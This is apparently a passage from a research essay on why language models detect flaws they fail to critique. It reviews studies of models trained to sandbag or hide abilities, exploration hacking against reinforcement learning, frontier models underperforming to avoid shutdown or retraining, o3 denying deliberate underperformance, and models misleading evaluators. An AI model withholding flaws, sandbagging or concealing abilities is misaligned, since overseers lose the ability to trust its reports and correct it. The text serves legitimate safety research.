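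The idealized problem assumes that exactly one answer is wrong and that neither debater can feasibly determine which. The second assumption fails if A built the argument around a known divisor, because A then knows which claim is false, and B's estimates are no longer the best that either debater could give. Real arguments may also contain several errors that depend on one another, and two models may differ in which errors they can find.

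Even if the method works perfectly, the overseer learns only a well-founded probability that the argument fails, not where it fails. A critique must identify where, so the gap would still be open. But it would do less harm, because the overseer could reject the argument without having to trust an unsupported "yes".

### What a model is ready to say

The obfuscated argument has a flaw that nobody can find. A missing route is a different problem, in which the model uses the information but can't report it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which provides some of the most direct evidence on this. The researchers looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

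At each position in a text, a language model has a vector of activations that its layers update one after another. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every word or word fragment it might output next. The researchers measured how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ affects the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. They then averaged over a thousand prompts:

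J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at position t′. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and applying the usual conversion to scores gives a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model say. This method is called the Jacobian lens. Because of the averaging, it captures a general tendency to say a word rather than an effect specific to one prompt.

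When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. Swapping the Soccer component of the activations for Rugby made the model answer "Rugby". The researchers then took concept representations they had found without the lens and split each into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the verbalizable part, swapping the remainder had no effect on the answer. Most of a concept's representation can therefore be in a form that the model can't directly report.

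In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the verbalizable part. The model then reported that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. The edit therefore left detection of the anomaly intact while corrupting a fact that the model would need to explain it. This is a plausible way for a detection–critique gap to arise, but the experiment didn't measure one, because the researchers tested detection and knowledge of that fact in separate prompts and didn't ask for an explanation.

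In the other experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters to break each line in the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, and editing the count there didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers did appear, the model answered 46, and the same edit changed its answer to 65. This is a clear case of a model using information without verbalizing it, although asking for the count was enough to make the model verbalize it.

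The researchers also removed the ten strongest word components at every position across a range of layers. The model still classified sentiment and judged whether sentences were acceptable English about as well as before, but it got much worse at summarizing, translating and multi-step reasoning. This fits the idea that verdicts need less verbalizable information than explanations do. However, the researchers did not remove words the model was already likely to output next, which in a yes-or-no task would usually include the verdict.

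The model may still be able to state a flaw that doesn't appear in the lens. The lens lists single words or fragments, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and some abstract concepts may not appear clearly at all. A list of relevant words also isn't a critique. An overseer who saw "curve", "shortest" and "missing" would not learn from them what is missing from the proof about circles.

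The same paper cites a result that comes closer to showing a missing route. Bogdan and Lindsey found that models can represent a character's name or traits in different formats, depending on whether the text is discussing that character now or did so earlier. The model can use only the format for the current character to answer explicit questions. A critic might have the same difficulty with a contradiction between two distant parts of a story, and asking it to revisit the characters one at a time might help.

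Training can also change what is verbalizable. The Anthropic researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the lens during uninterrupted tasks, and the model's dishonesty score on a test about fabricated bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the components for these and similar words raised the score to 0.22. A critic trained to name flaws on request might likewise begin to represent them in verbalizable form while it reads. But the model could already talk about honesty, so the experiment doesn't show that training can enable a model to express information it could never put into words before.

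### Chess concepts that AlphaZero could not state

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, doesn't produce language, so no prompt can get it to explain a move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn from it anyway. They searched its internal activations for concepts and kept those that were both learnable by another network from example positions and new, meaning that human games didn't already express them well.

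Four grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each, in three phases:

1. They tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts.
2. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to the puzzles.
3. They tried to solve new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts.

All four did better in the last phase than in the first. Nobody had defined the concepts for them, so this is some evidence that people can learn from a machine without having the knowledge put into words. For oversight, it suggests examples of flawed and sound answers might work where critiques fail, especially if the judgement depends on many weak cues.

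The evidence is thin, though. If the puzzles were evenly divided, each phase had only 12 to 16, so a single extra solution would raise a grandmaster's score by six to eight percentage points. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from easier puzzles in the last phase. Ruling this out would require a control group of grandmasters who spent the middle phase on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The method also failed for one concept. And because Schut and colleagues selected concepts for being teachable, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way. Grandmasters are also exceptionally good at learning from chess positions, and an ordinary overseer may not learn as well from examples.

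Examples used in place of critiques can also teach the overseer the model's errors. People can check whether a chess move is good by playing on or by consulting other strong programs, but in a task where nobody can check the verdicts independently, the examples' labels would come from the model itself. If the model tended to flag sound answers written in an unusual style, the overseer would learn to do the same, along with the real skill.

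### Inarticulable, or not yet elicited

One objection is that "inarticulable" may only mean "not yet elicited". The line-width experiment supports this. The model could report the count, but a researcher who had watched it break lines, found no numbers in the lens and seen that editing them had no effect could have concluded that it couldn't. Failed attempts can't prove that no better question exists, and even with a single prompt, a rare valid critique may not have come up yet.

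But some results would make it credible that information about a flaw has no route to the model's words. Researchers would first need to show that the model uses this information to reach its verdict. They would then have to ask about the flaw directly, in many ways, and find that the information enters neither the model's answers nor the verbalizable part of its activations. The same questions should succeed with other flaws that are about as hard to describe. Otherwise, the questions may just have been bad. If a little training on unrelated flaws then brought out the missing critiques, the route probably already existed.

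Researchers could test the claim about weak cues by collecting statements of a model's reasons at several lengths, hiding the verdicts, and asking people or another model to predict each verdict from the statement. If predictions from short statements are hardly better than guessing and accuracy rises slowly as the statements include more cues, the judgement does depend on many weak cues. If one well-chosen sentence is enough to predict most of the verdicts, a short explanation existed and nobody had found it. This could easily happen. The Llama model that couldn't work out which poems were "better" would have seemed to face a subtle question of taste, but the only criterion was whether the poem mentioned the sun.

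## Persistent gaps where the model withholds what it detects

A model withholds a critique when it could state a flaw in terms an overseer could check, but doesn't. Suppose the critic of the quiet king's story notes in its private reasoning that the setting is a video game, then tells the overseer only that the summary could be more detailed. The private reasoning shows that the model had the critique. Without that record, an overseer can't easily tell whether the model withheld a critique or couldn't write one.

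### Habit or policy

Withholding can be a habit learned in training. If raters preferred agreeable or brief responses, training will have made the model less likely to mention faults it detects. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that models can become overly agreeable when the preference signal is too strong. CriticGPT similarly learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the bugs inserted into its training data. A model with such a habit does not benefit from the overseer missing any particular flaw.

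A model can also withhold flaws strategically, because disclosing them would defeat some aim. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that scans code for vulnerabilities and withholds some to exploit later. It would still report the vulnerabilities its overseer would find anyway, since missing those would look suspicious.

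The two causes can produce the same gap, but they predict different responses when conditions change.

| Change | If the cause is a habit | If the cause is a policy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for every flaw and welcomes criticism | Many of the missing critiques appear | Critiques that would defeat the aim stay missing |
| Training rewards complete critiques | Omissions become rarer for most kinds of flaw | Omissions become rarer mainly where the overseer can tell that something is missing |
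| Someone else wrote the answer | Omissions depend on how unwelcome criticism would be | Omissions depend on whether the flaw serves the aim, for example because a copy of the model planted it |

These are only tendencies. A model that withholds flaws out of strong habit may keep doing so after one request to report them, and a model that withholds them to serve an aim may disclose a flaw if refusing would expose the model.

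The effect of authorship on a model's ratings is especially easy to misread. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for software problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. When a patch was presented in a new conversation as the user's, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. In another test, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve a patch written by following malicious instructions hidden in the code.

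Telling a model that it had written the patch didn't produce this leniency. A model with a policy of protecting its own work should respond to that information if it believed it, so the result is evidence against such a policy. Khullar and colleagues think the bias is unlikely to share its roots with deliberate collusion between models. The bias appeared in ratings, so it lowers detection as well. If researchers test detection in a new conversation but ask for critiques in the one where the model wrote the answer, the change of setting alone could create a gap.

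### Models trained to hide an ability

Researchers have trained models to withhold abilities, so that they know what is missing when they try to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password.

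One of the five tasks was code critique. GPT-4 inserted mistakes into working programs and explained each one, producing 3,726 examples. A critique counted as correct if its text was similar enough to GPT-4's explanation. This standard is loose because a critique can resemble the explanation and still get the mistake wrong.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, this took a few hundred demonstrations. Critiques also improved after very few demonstrations, but never reached the level the model showed with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the hidden critic had learned through reinforcement learning, which gave better results than imitating GPT-4's explanations. When they used demonstrations from the hidden critic itself, performance came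 very close to that level.

An overseer who needs the model's help won't have demonstrations that good. When Greenblatt and colleagues also tried demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models did better than the weaker one, but often far worse than they could with the password. Practice on a type of task that the researchers hadn't locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

Rewarding correct answers instead of supplying demonstrations also recovered most of the critique and coding ability, provided that the locked model still produced a correct answer sometimes. This worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that good solutions rarely came up.

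A password lock is a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect it against clever prompts. Finke and colleagues argue that unlocking such a model may therefore be evidence of a weak lock rather than a strong method, and they built a harder test in October 2026.

Their dataset contains 500 pieces of C and C++ code with one vulnerability each. Half are of kinds that a small model, standing in for the overseer, usually finds, and half are of kinds it usually misses. On the test examples, the larger model found about 98% of the easy vulnerabilities and 71% of the hard ones before any training to withhold. The overseer model found about 91% and 8%. Finke and colleagues then trained the larger model to report easy vulnerabilities and keep quiet about hard ones. They measured three properties:

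- Selectivity is how much more often the model reports easy vulnerabilities than hard ones.
- Robustness is how rarely it reports hard vulnerabilities when researchers try to elicit them.
- Retention is how often its hidden reasoning still identifies the hard vulnerability correctly.

This model retains the ability to critique, since the critique it withholds is already written out in words. Finke and colleagues rate their final model as robust to prompting, including ten rounds of questions from the overseer model, but only partly robust to further training.

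Ordinary spot checks can mislead an overseer if the model reports only the flaws the overseer could find alone. The model will do well when tested on those flaws, even though it withholds others. Planted flaws are a better test, but only if the model expects the overseer to miss them without its help.

### Audits for deliberate underperformance

The researchers in those experiments knew that the model was hiding something, whereas an auditor has to find out whether it is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless given a password. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could cause false alarms.

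A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using deception probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging. Its judgement counted as correct if that confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Confidence without training | Confidence with training |
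|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors correctly judged one of the five models without training and two with it. After the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better judgements, but the probes also gave false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to do so.

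Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the relevant test fully restored both sandbaggers' performance. Demonstrations from other tests were ineffective. The auditors ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, where later analysis suggests it would have exposed the model. The method removes sandbagging better than it detects it, because a demonstration sometimes improved benign models too. A critic that improved after one example could likewise have been withholding critiques, or it could have learned what the overseer wanted.

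The study used ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors, so Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a detection rate. The tests also had clear right answers, and underperformance may be harder to spot in critiques, where even an honest critic has to choose what to mention.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports detection rates for a statistic that measures how well a model's results on individual test items fit the pattern expected from ordinary models. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine models, the statistic flagged 28 of 31 runs with targeted underperformance but only 11 of 31 with uniform underperformance, presumably because a model that does worse everywhere looks like a weaker model. A critic that withheld only hard-to-find flaws might also escape detection, because weaker models miss those flaws too.

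Another possible sign of withholding is a score well below chance on a forced-choice test, which neuropsychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at chance, so a score well below that shows that they know the answers and are avoiding them. One could ask a critic which of two critiques is valid, and a score of only 35 correct out of 100 pairs would be very unlikely from guessing. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a score at chance doesn't rule out withholding.

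### Extracting secrets and rewarding confessions

Withheld information may come out if someone asks in the right way. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it.
- One followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but wouldn't decode it for the user.
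- One gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. The most effective techniques had the secret-keeping model continue a partly written line of dialogue that led up to the disclosure. With these, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. When the auditor relied on direct questions, all the techniques largely failed to reveal the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

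Reading the models' internal activations worked less well. When someone asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without first retrieving it, so the secret may not be in its activations at that point. A probe could miss a withheld flaw for the same reason.

The auditors also had a large advantage. They knew what kind of secret to look for, had only two options for the gender, and got five guesses at the instruction. Someone overseeing a critic doesn't know whether there is a secret at all. Cywiński and colleagues add that secrets that arise during ordinary training may be harder to extract than those added by a single round of fine-tuning.

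OpenAI instead tried to change the incentive by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and stating whether it followed each one. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its reasoning that the counts may not be exact, but still labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)". In its confession, it reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

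In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not just of those with misconduct, so if the model misbehaved half the time, it would have left about 9% of its misconduct unconfessed. The researchers also trained the model with a reward that it could exploit. Its main answers got worse by a stronger judge's standards, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures to comply.

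The same design could help when a critic withholds flaws out of habitual agreeableness, because a critic scored separately for candour loses no reward by reporting an unwelcome flaw. It is less promising when the critic withholds them as a deliberate policy. Developers may still act on what a critic discloses, so a critic whose aim depends on their ignorance has a reason to stay silent even if the training reward favours disclosure.

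OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. In those cases it withheld nothing, because it hadn't detected the problem. But successful concealment would also look like confusion, so this explanation is least certain in the cases that matter most, where the model may have concealed a problem it detected.

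A confession can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) put yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models as well as known sandbaggers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions, including one on whether it was trained to imitate a weaker model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly answered yes to 6 of 11.

### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. A common method samples several critiques of the same answer and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

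Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for critique i, and a positive Aᵢ makes that critique more likely in future. Suppose the reward is 1 for naming the flaw and 0 otherwise. If one critique in a group of eight names the flaw, its reward is above the group average of 0.125, so training strengthens it. If none does, every reward equals the average, so training strengthens none of them.

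A critic that names flaws in 5% of its attempts would produce about 400 useful critiques in 8,000 samples, which is plenty to learn from. One that names them once in 100,000 attempts would probably produce none, and training could then fail just as it would if the model had no such ability. The reward might still rise if the critic named other, less important flaws. Under DeepSeek's rubric, for example, naming one of two fatal errors was enough for full reward.

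Exploration hacking is when a model deliberately limits what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can work by training 14-billion-parameter Qwen models to underperform in certain contexts. On coding problems, one model passed about 20% of the test cases in those contexts and about 65% elsewhere. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code did not raise the strongly trained version's low pass rate, but it did restore the performance of a more weakly trained version. On biosecurity questions, a model rewarded for accuracy got worse in the context where it had been trained to underperform and improved in the other.

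Supervised training on good examples restored performance where reinforcement learning had failed, taking ten training steps on the biosecurity questions and about a hundred on the coding problems. The coding examples came from a smaller model, which is encouraging for overseers weaker than the model they supervise. But the researchers had first used tests to select the smaller model's best solutions. Selecting good critiques would require someone to recognize which ones identify real flaws.

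More finely graded rewards also made resistance harder, because training can still reinforce the better attempts when none fully succeeds. This suggests giving a critic partial credit for finding the part of a proof or program that contains the error.

Models also needed strong training to resist reinforcement learning. When Jang and colleagues only prompted a model to underperform on a coding benchmark, reinforcement learning restored its performance within 100 steps, while a model they had trained to underperform kept underperforming for more than 500. They also found that another language model could reliably distinguish the underperforming models from weaker ones by reading their outputs. Reading transcripts failed in the AISI audit, so such monitoring may work well on some withholding models and poorly on others.

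Jang and colleagues also looked for exploration hacking in frontier models that nobody had trained to do it. In a simulated setting, they told the models that high scores on biology questions would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the instructions also included a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When the researchers told the models only that they were in training, most answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers for safety reasons.

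The rates were somewhat higher when models found the information in files rather than in their instructions. A judge model classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information, and 17.9% when they contained the least. Many models reasoned about the training situation but did not underperform, so Jang and colleagues conclude that current models are more capable of this behaviour than inclined to it.

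### Evidence from models nobody built to withhold

The models studied by Greenblatt, Taylor, Cywiński and Finke withhold what they detect because researchers trained them to. They show that a model can detect a flaw and stay silent while still being able to explain it, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces this behavior. When a gap appears after ordinary training, a misplaced threshold or a poor prompt explains it with fewer assumptions than a hidden aim does.

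Some models show signs of deliberate withholding even though nobody built them to do it. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed in a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Finke and colleagues cite 2026 incidents in which models under evaluation broke out of their test environments and misled their overseers. Neither example involves critiques, but both make it harder to dismiss the possibility that models deliberately withhold criticism.

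*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, also found no confirmed cases of sabotage when it tested four frontier models as coding assistants on safety research. Two of the models often refused to help, which also leaves work undone, but the overseer can see a refusal. UK AISI also searched its records of past tests for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though some models showed awareness that they were being tested.

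These results are evidence against widespread, careless sabotage. They are weaker evidence against sabotage by a model that has a reason to avoid detection, since it would try not to leave overt signs. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the same search usually succeeds when there is something to find. The AISI auditors knew that some of their five models might be sandbagging, yet they still cleared Cedar on their first attempt.

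## Tests that tell the explanations apart

If a gap persists after some elicitation, the model may still be under-elicited, the gap may be mismeasured, or the model may be unable to articulate the flaws it detects or may be withholding them. These explanations predict different results on the seven tests below. The order of the tests matters because later ones rely on earlier ones. For instance, if graders reject valid critiques, sampling more critiques or changing the model's incentives will seem useless even when it works.

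| Test | Under-elicited | Mismeasured | Inarticulable | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant cues and regrade critiques | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Repeat detection and critique on each flaw | Unexplained flaws vary between runs | Unexplained flaws share a cue or a grading dispute | The same flaws stay unexplained, mostly of one kind | The same flaws stay unexplained, mostly ones the overseer would miss |
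| Sample many critiques | Some name the flaw | No more name it than guessing would | None name it | Few or none name it |
| Ask for a location, correction or counterexample | Often works | Fails if the detector used a cue | May work where prose fails | Fails for withheld flaws |
| Change the incentive or hide the author | Little change | Little change | Little change | Missing critiques appear |
| Use a more expert overseer | Little change | Expert accepts critiques that others rejected | Expert accepts critiques if only knowledge was lacking | Little change |
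| Train lightly, then test new flaw types | Critiques improve | Little change | Little change | Critiques improve if the cause is habit, less if it is policy |

These are tendencies, and a real result will often fit more than one column.

### Checking the measurement

Researchers can remove a cue such as writing style by having another model rewrite every answer in the same style, then measure detection again. If detection falls to the level of critique, the cue explains the gap. When they can't remove a cue, they can compare cases that share it. Phan and colleagues had a probe that separated ordinary reasoning from reasoning in which the model silently recovered from an inserted error. The probe might have been responding to the odd style of the altered reasoning, so they also ran it on altered reasoning in which the model did not recover. If the probe classed these cases as recoveries too,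 it would be detecting style.

Regrading can change the result a lot when the original grader looked for only one planted flaw. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered source passages to support a false claim, then had models answer questions from the altered passages and judge the answers against the originals. Some judges appeared to raise false alarms by flagging answers that had avoided the false claim. Human reviewers rechecked 25 of these flags and found no genuine false alarms. In each case, the judge had found a different real error, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear.

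A grader can also be less strict about location. In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators often disagreed about the exact step, but pairs of them chose steps within one of each other 64% of the time. Accepting neighbouring steps would give credit to some defensible critiques that a stricter grader would reject, but also to more guesses.

Once the grades are reliable, researchers can run detection and critique several times on each answer. A flaw that the model names in one critique out of twenty will usually appear at least once in fifty critiques, so the flaws that never appear are the ones worth testing further.

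Any test that asks the model a second time needs a control for the effect of being asked again. Yeadon and colleagues let their checkers revise a verdict after seeing the correct answer, and in a separate condition only invited them to reconsider. The difference between the two conditions shows the effect of the answer. Similarly, a critic told that honesty will be rewarded might find more flaws only because it looked a second time.

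### Asking for a location, a correction or a number

A model that writes a poor critique may still fix the answer. If asked to correct the summary of the quiet king's story with the smallest possible change, a critic might insert "in a video game", and the overseer could see the flaw from the edit. Saunders and colleagues found that their larger models could improve summaries directly, without a critique. Choosing the best of eight such revisions may even have worked better than revising with critiques. But a revision can improve an answer by rewriting all of it, so only a small edit shows that the model identified the flaw.

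*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) suggests that corrections can also help models locate errors. Models had trouble finding the error in a student's solution even when given the correct solution. They did better when given a corrected version of the student's solution. But another model wrote these corrections with access to the correct solution, which an overseer on a hard task wouldn't have.

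A model may be able to locate an error that it fails to correct. Correction was the hardest task for every model on *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of false scientific statements. How well models located errors also depended heavily on the kind of flaw. On one measure, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.69 at locating negated statements and 0.13 at locating swapped names or terms. An average over both would hide that the model can report one kind of flaw but mostly not the other.

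A model can also cite the right sentence without recognizing the error in it. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, the models cited the erroneous sentence in 69% of cases on average, compared with the 12.6% expected at random. But they often judged both notes to be erroneous, and in 38% of those pairs they cited the erroneous sentence in one note and its correct counterpart in the other. They may have picked the sentence because it was a kind that often contains errors, such as a diagnosis. Testing the model on a corrected version of the answer, as with sampled critiques, would reveal this.

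Asking a model for a number, such as its confidence, sometimes reveals information missing from its verbal answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal activations and asked it whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence separated real alterations from sham ones with an AUC of 0.647. But when Goel and colleagues asked for confidence scores on their corrupted arithmetic problems, the scores collapsed to two extreme values, and the model was wrong about equally often at both.

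### Changing the incentive or the apparent author

If a critic withholds flaws, it may name more of them when disclosure costs it nothing or when it doesn't recognize its own work. The simplest version of the test shows the model the same flawed answer once as its own and once as someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with 14 open-source models. He placed an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own response and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

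blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own response, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

Further evidence suggests that the blind spot is a habit rather than an attempt by the models to protect their work. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and a policy of concealment would be unlikely to change so much in response to one word. Light fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui also found that common training datasets contain almost no examples of a model correcting itself.

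The size of the effect depends on using inserted errors. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may be unable to recognize the rest in any setting. He also measured recovery by the final answer, so a model could recover without explaining what was wrong.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote an answer has little effect on its leniency, so the test has to move the answer from the model's turn to the user's. The leniency may then disappear. Selvam and Ghosh gave every answer to three judges, including the model that had written it. That model caught planted errors 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges (confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7).

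Comparing judges on the same answer was essential to this result. Grok's answers were harder for all three judges, so comparing how Grok judged its own answers with how it judged other models' answers would have confused leniency with difficulty. The average hides variation between the judges. In exploratory figures for each model, Gemini was 6 points more likely than the other judges to catch errors in its own answers, while GPT and Grok were nearly 4 points less likely.

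Reading a model's reasoning can make the incentive test unnecessary. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes reasoning models that noticed a contradiction in a question, settled on an interpretation and answered without mentioning the problem. The models could describe these flaws, since they had already done so in their reasoning. However, the reasoning doesn't establish a motive, and a habit of always producing an answer would explain the omission.

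Prompts that encourage criticism also need to be tested on correct answers. When Goel and colleagues told models to recheck their work after a probe had detected corruption, the instruction led models to change correct answers to wrong ones about as often as it led them to fix wrong ones.

### Whether another model has the same signal

A detector may use information specific to one model, such as whether it remembers a fact, or information that any capable reader could get from the text. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) developed a control that helps distinguish these, using three models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). Each probe predicted whether a target model would answer a question correctly. A self-probe read the target's own activations on the question, and a peer probe read another model's. If the peer probe predicts the target's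 correctness as well as the self-probe does, the signal is not private to the target.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. But this comparison can hide private knowledge, because models tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. These models' results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Even if a peer's activations revealed only whether the peer itself would succeed, a probe that used them to predict the target's success would be right on about 80% of factual questions.

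Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on disagreement subsets, which contain only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On these questions, a probe that predicts the same result for the target as for the peer is always wrong. They still trained the probes on questions where the models agreed as well as ones where they disagreed, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to predict the opposite of the peer's result.

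On the disagreement subsets, self-probes beat peer probes for all three models on all three factual datasets. The advantage was about 5% of the gap between the best peer probe's AUC and a perfect score. It emerged in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a model retrieving facts from its own memory. On the two mathematical datasets, peer probes did about as well as self-probes or better, so one model's activations seem to indicate how hard a mathematics problem is for another.

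The factual advantage is statistically significant but weak. In a version of the experiment that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the published differences imply that self-probes had an AUC of about 0.49 to 0.57 on two of the factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. So on the questions where models disagreed, even a model's own activations were hardly better than guessing. Selecting those questions also puts the peer at a disadvantage, because any sign of its own success in its activations now corresponds to the other model's failure. Some of the 5% advantage may come from this handicap.

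These probes predicted, before a model answered a question, whether its answer would be correct. To study critiques, researchers could have two models read the same finished answers, train probes on both models to predict which answers are flawed, and score the probes on the answers where the models' verdicts differ.

Detection could still be real if two models shared the signal, because both can find a real flaw in the text. In the logic task from Villuri and colleagues, the signal was real but not specific to the small model that always answered YES. A probe on a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, had an AUC of 0.990, slightly better than the probe on the small model.

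A shared signal lets the overseer also ask a peer model for a critique. If the peer states the flaw, then the flaw can be put into words, and the overseer still has to find out why the first model didn't do so. A private signal might be less useful for critiques, because it could mean only that the model doesn't recall the fact an answer asserts, which is a reason for doubt but not a flaw it can name.

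### A worked example with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much one test should change our beliefs. Every number in this example is invented. Before any elicitation, a researcher gives each explanation a probability, called a prior. They also estimate how likely the gap is to survive a serious attempt at elicitation if that explanation is the right one. Multiplying the two gives:

- under-elicited: 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.150
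- mismeasured: 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.240
- inarticulable: 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135
- withheld: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.040

The products add up to 0.565, the overall chance that the gap survives. If it does, dividing each product by 0.565 gives new probabilities, or posteriors, of about 0.27 for under-elicited, 0.42 for mismeasured, 0.24 for inarticulable and 0.07 for withheld. If the gap closes instead, the same calculation with the chances of closing (0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2) gives about 0.80, 0.14, 0.03 and 0.02.

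A persistent gap raises the probability of withholding only from 5% to 7%, because mismeasurement and flaws the model can't put into words also predict that the gap will persist, and both were more likely to begin with. The researcher should next check the measurement, since mismeasurement is now the leading explanation.

The result also depends on how good the elicitation was. Suppose the researcher only reworded the prompt once, so that an under-elicited gap would have survived with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3. The posterior for under-elicitation is then 0.49, almost the same as its prior. A second attempt adds little if it resembles the first, because whatever made the first prompt fail will probably make the second fail too. Multiplying by 0.3 again would be a mistake unless the second attempt was quite different.

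If the prior for withholding is instead 30%, and the priors for the other three explanations shrink in proportion, a surviving gap raises the probability of withholding to about 38%. The odds of withholding rise by the same factor of about 1.45 in both cases, so the difference between 7% and 38% comes almost entirely from the priors. Two researchers who disagree about how often models withhold flaws won't settle the disagreement by checking whether gaps persist.

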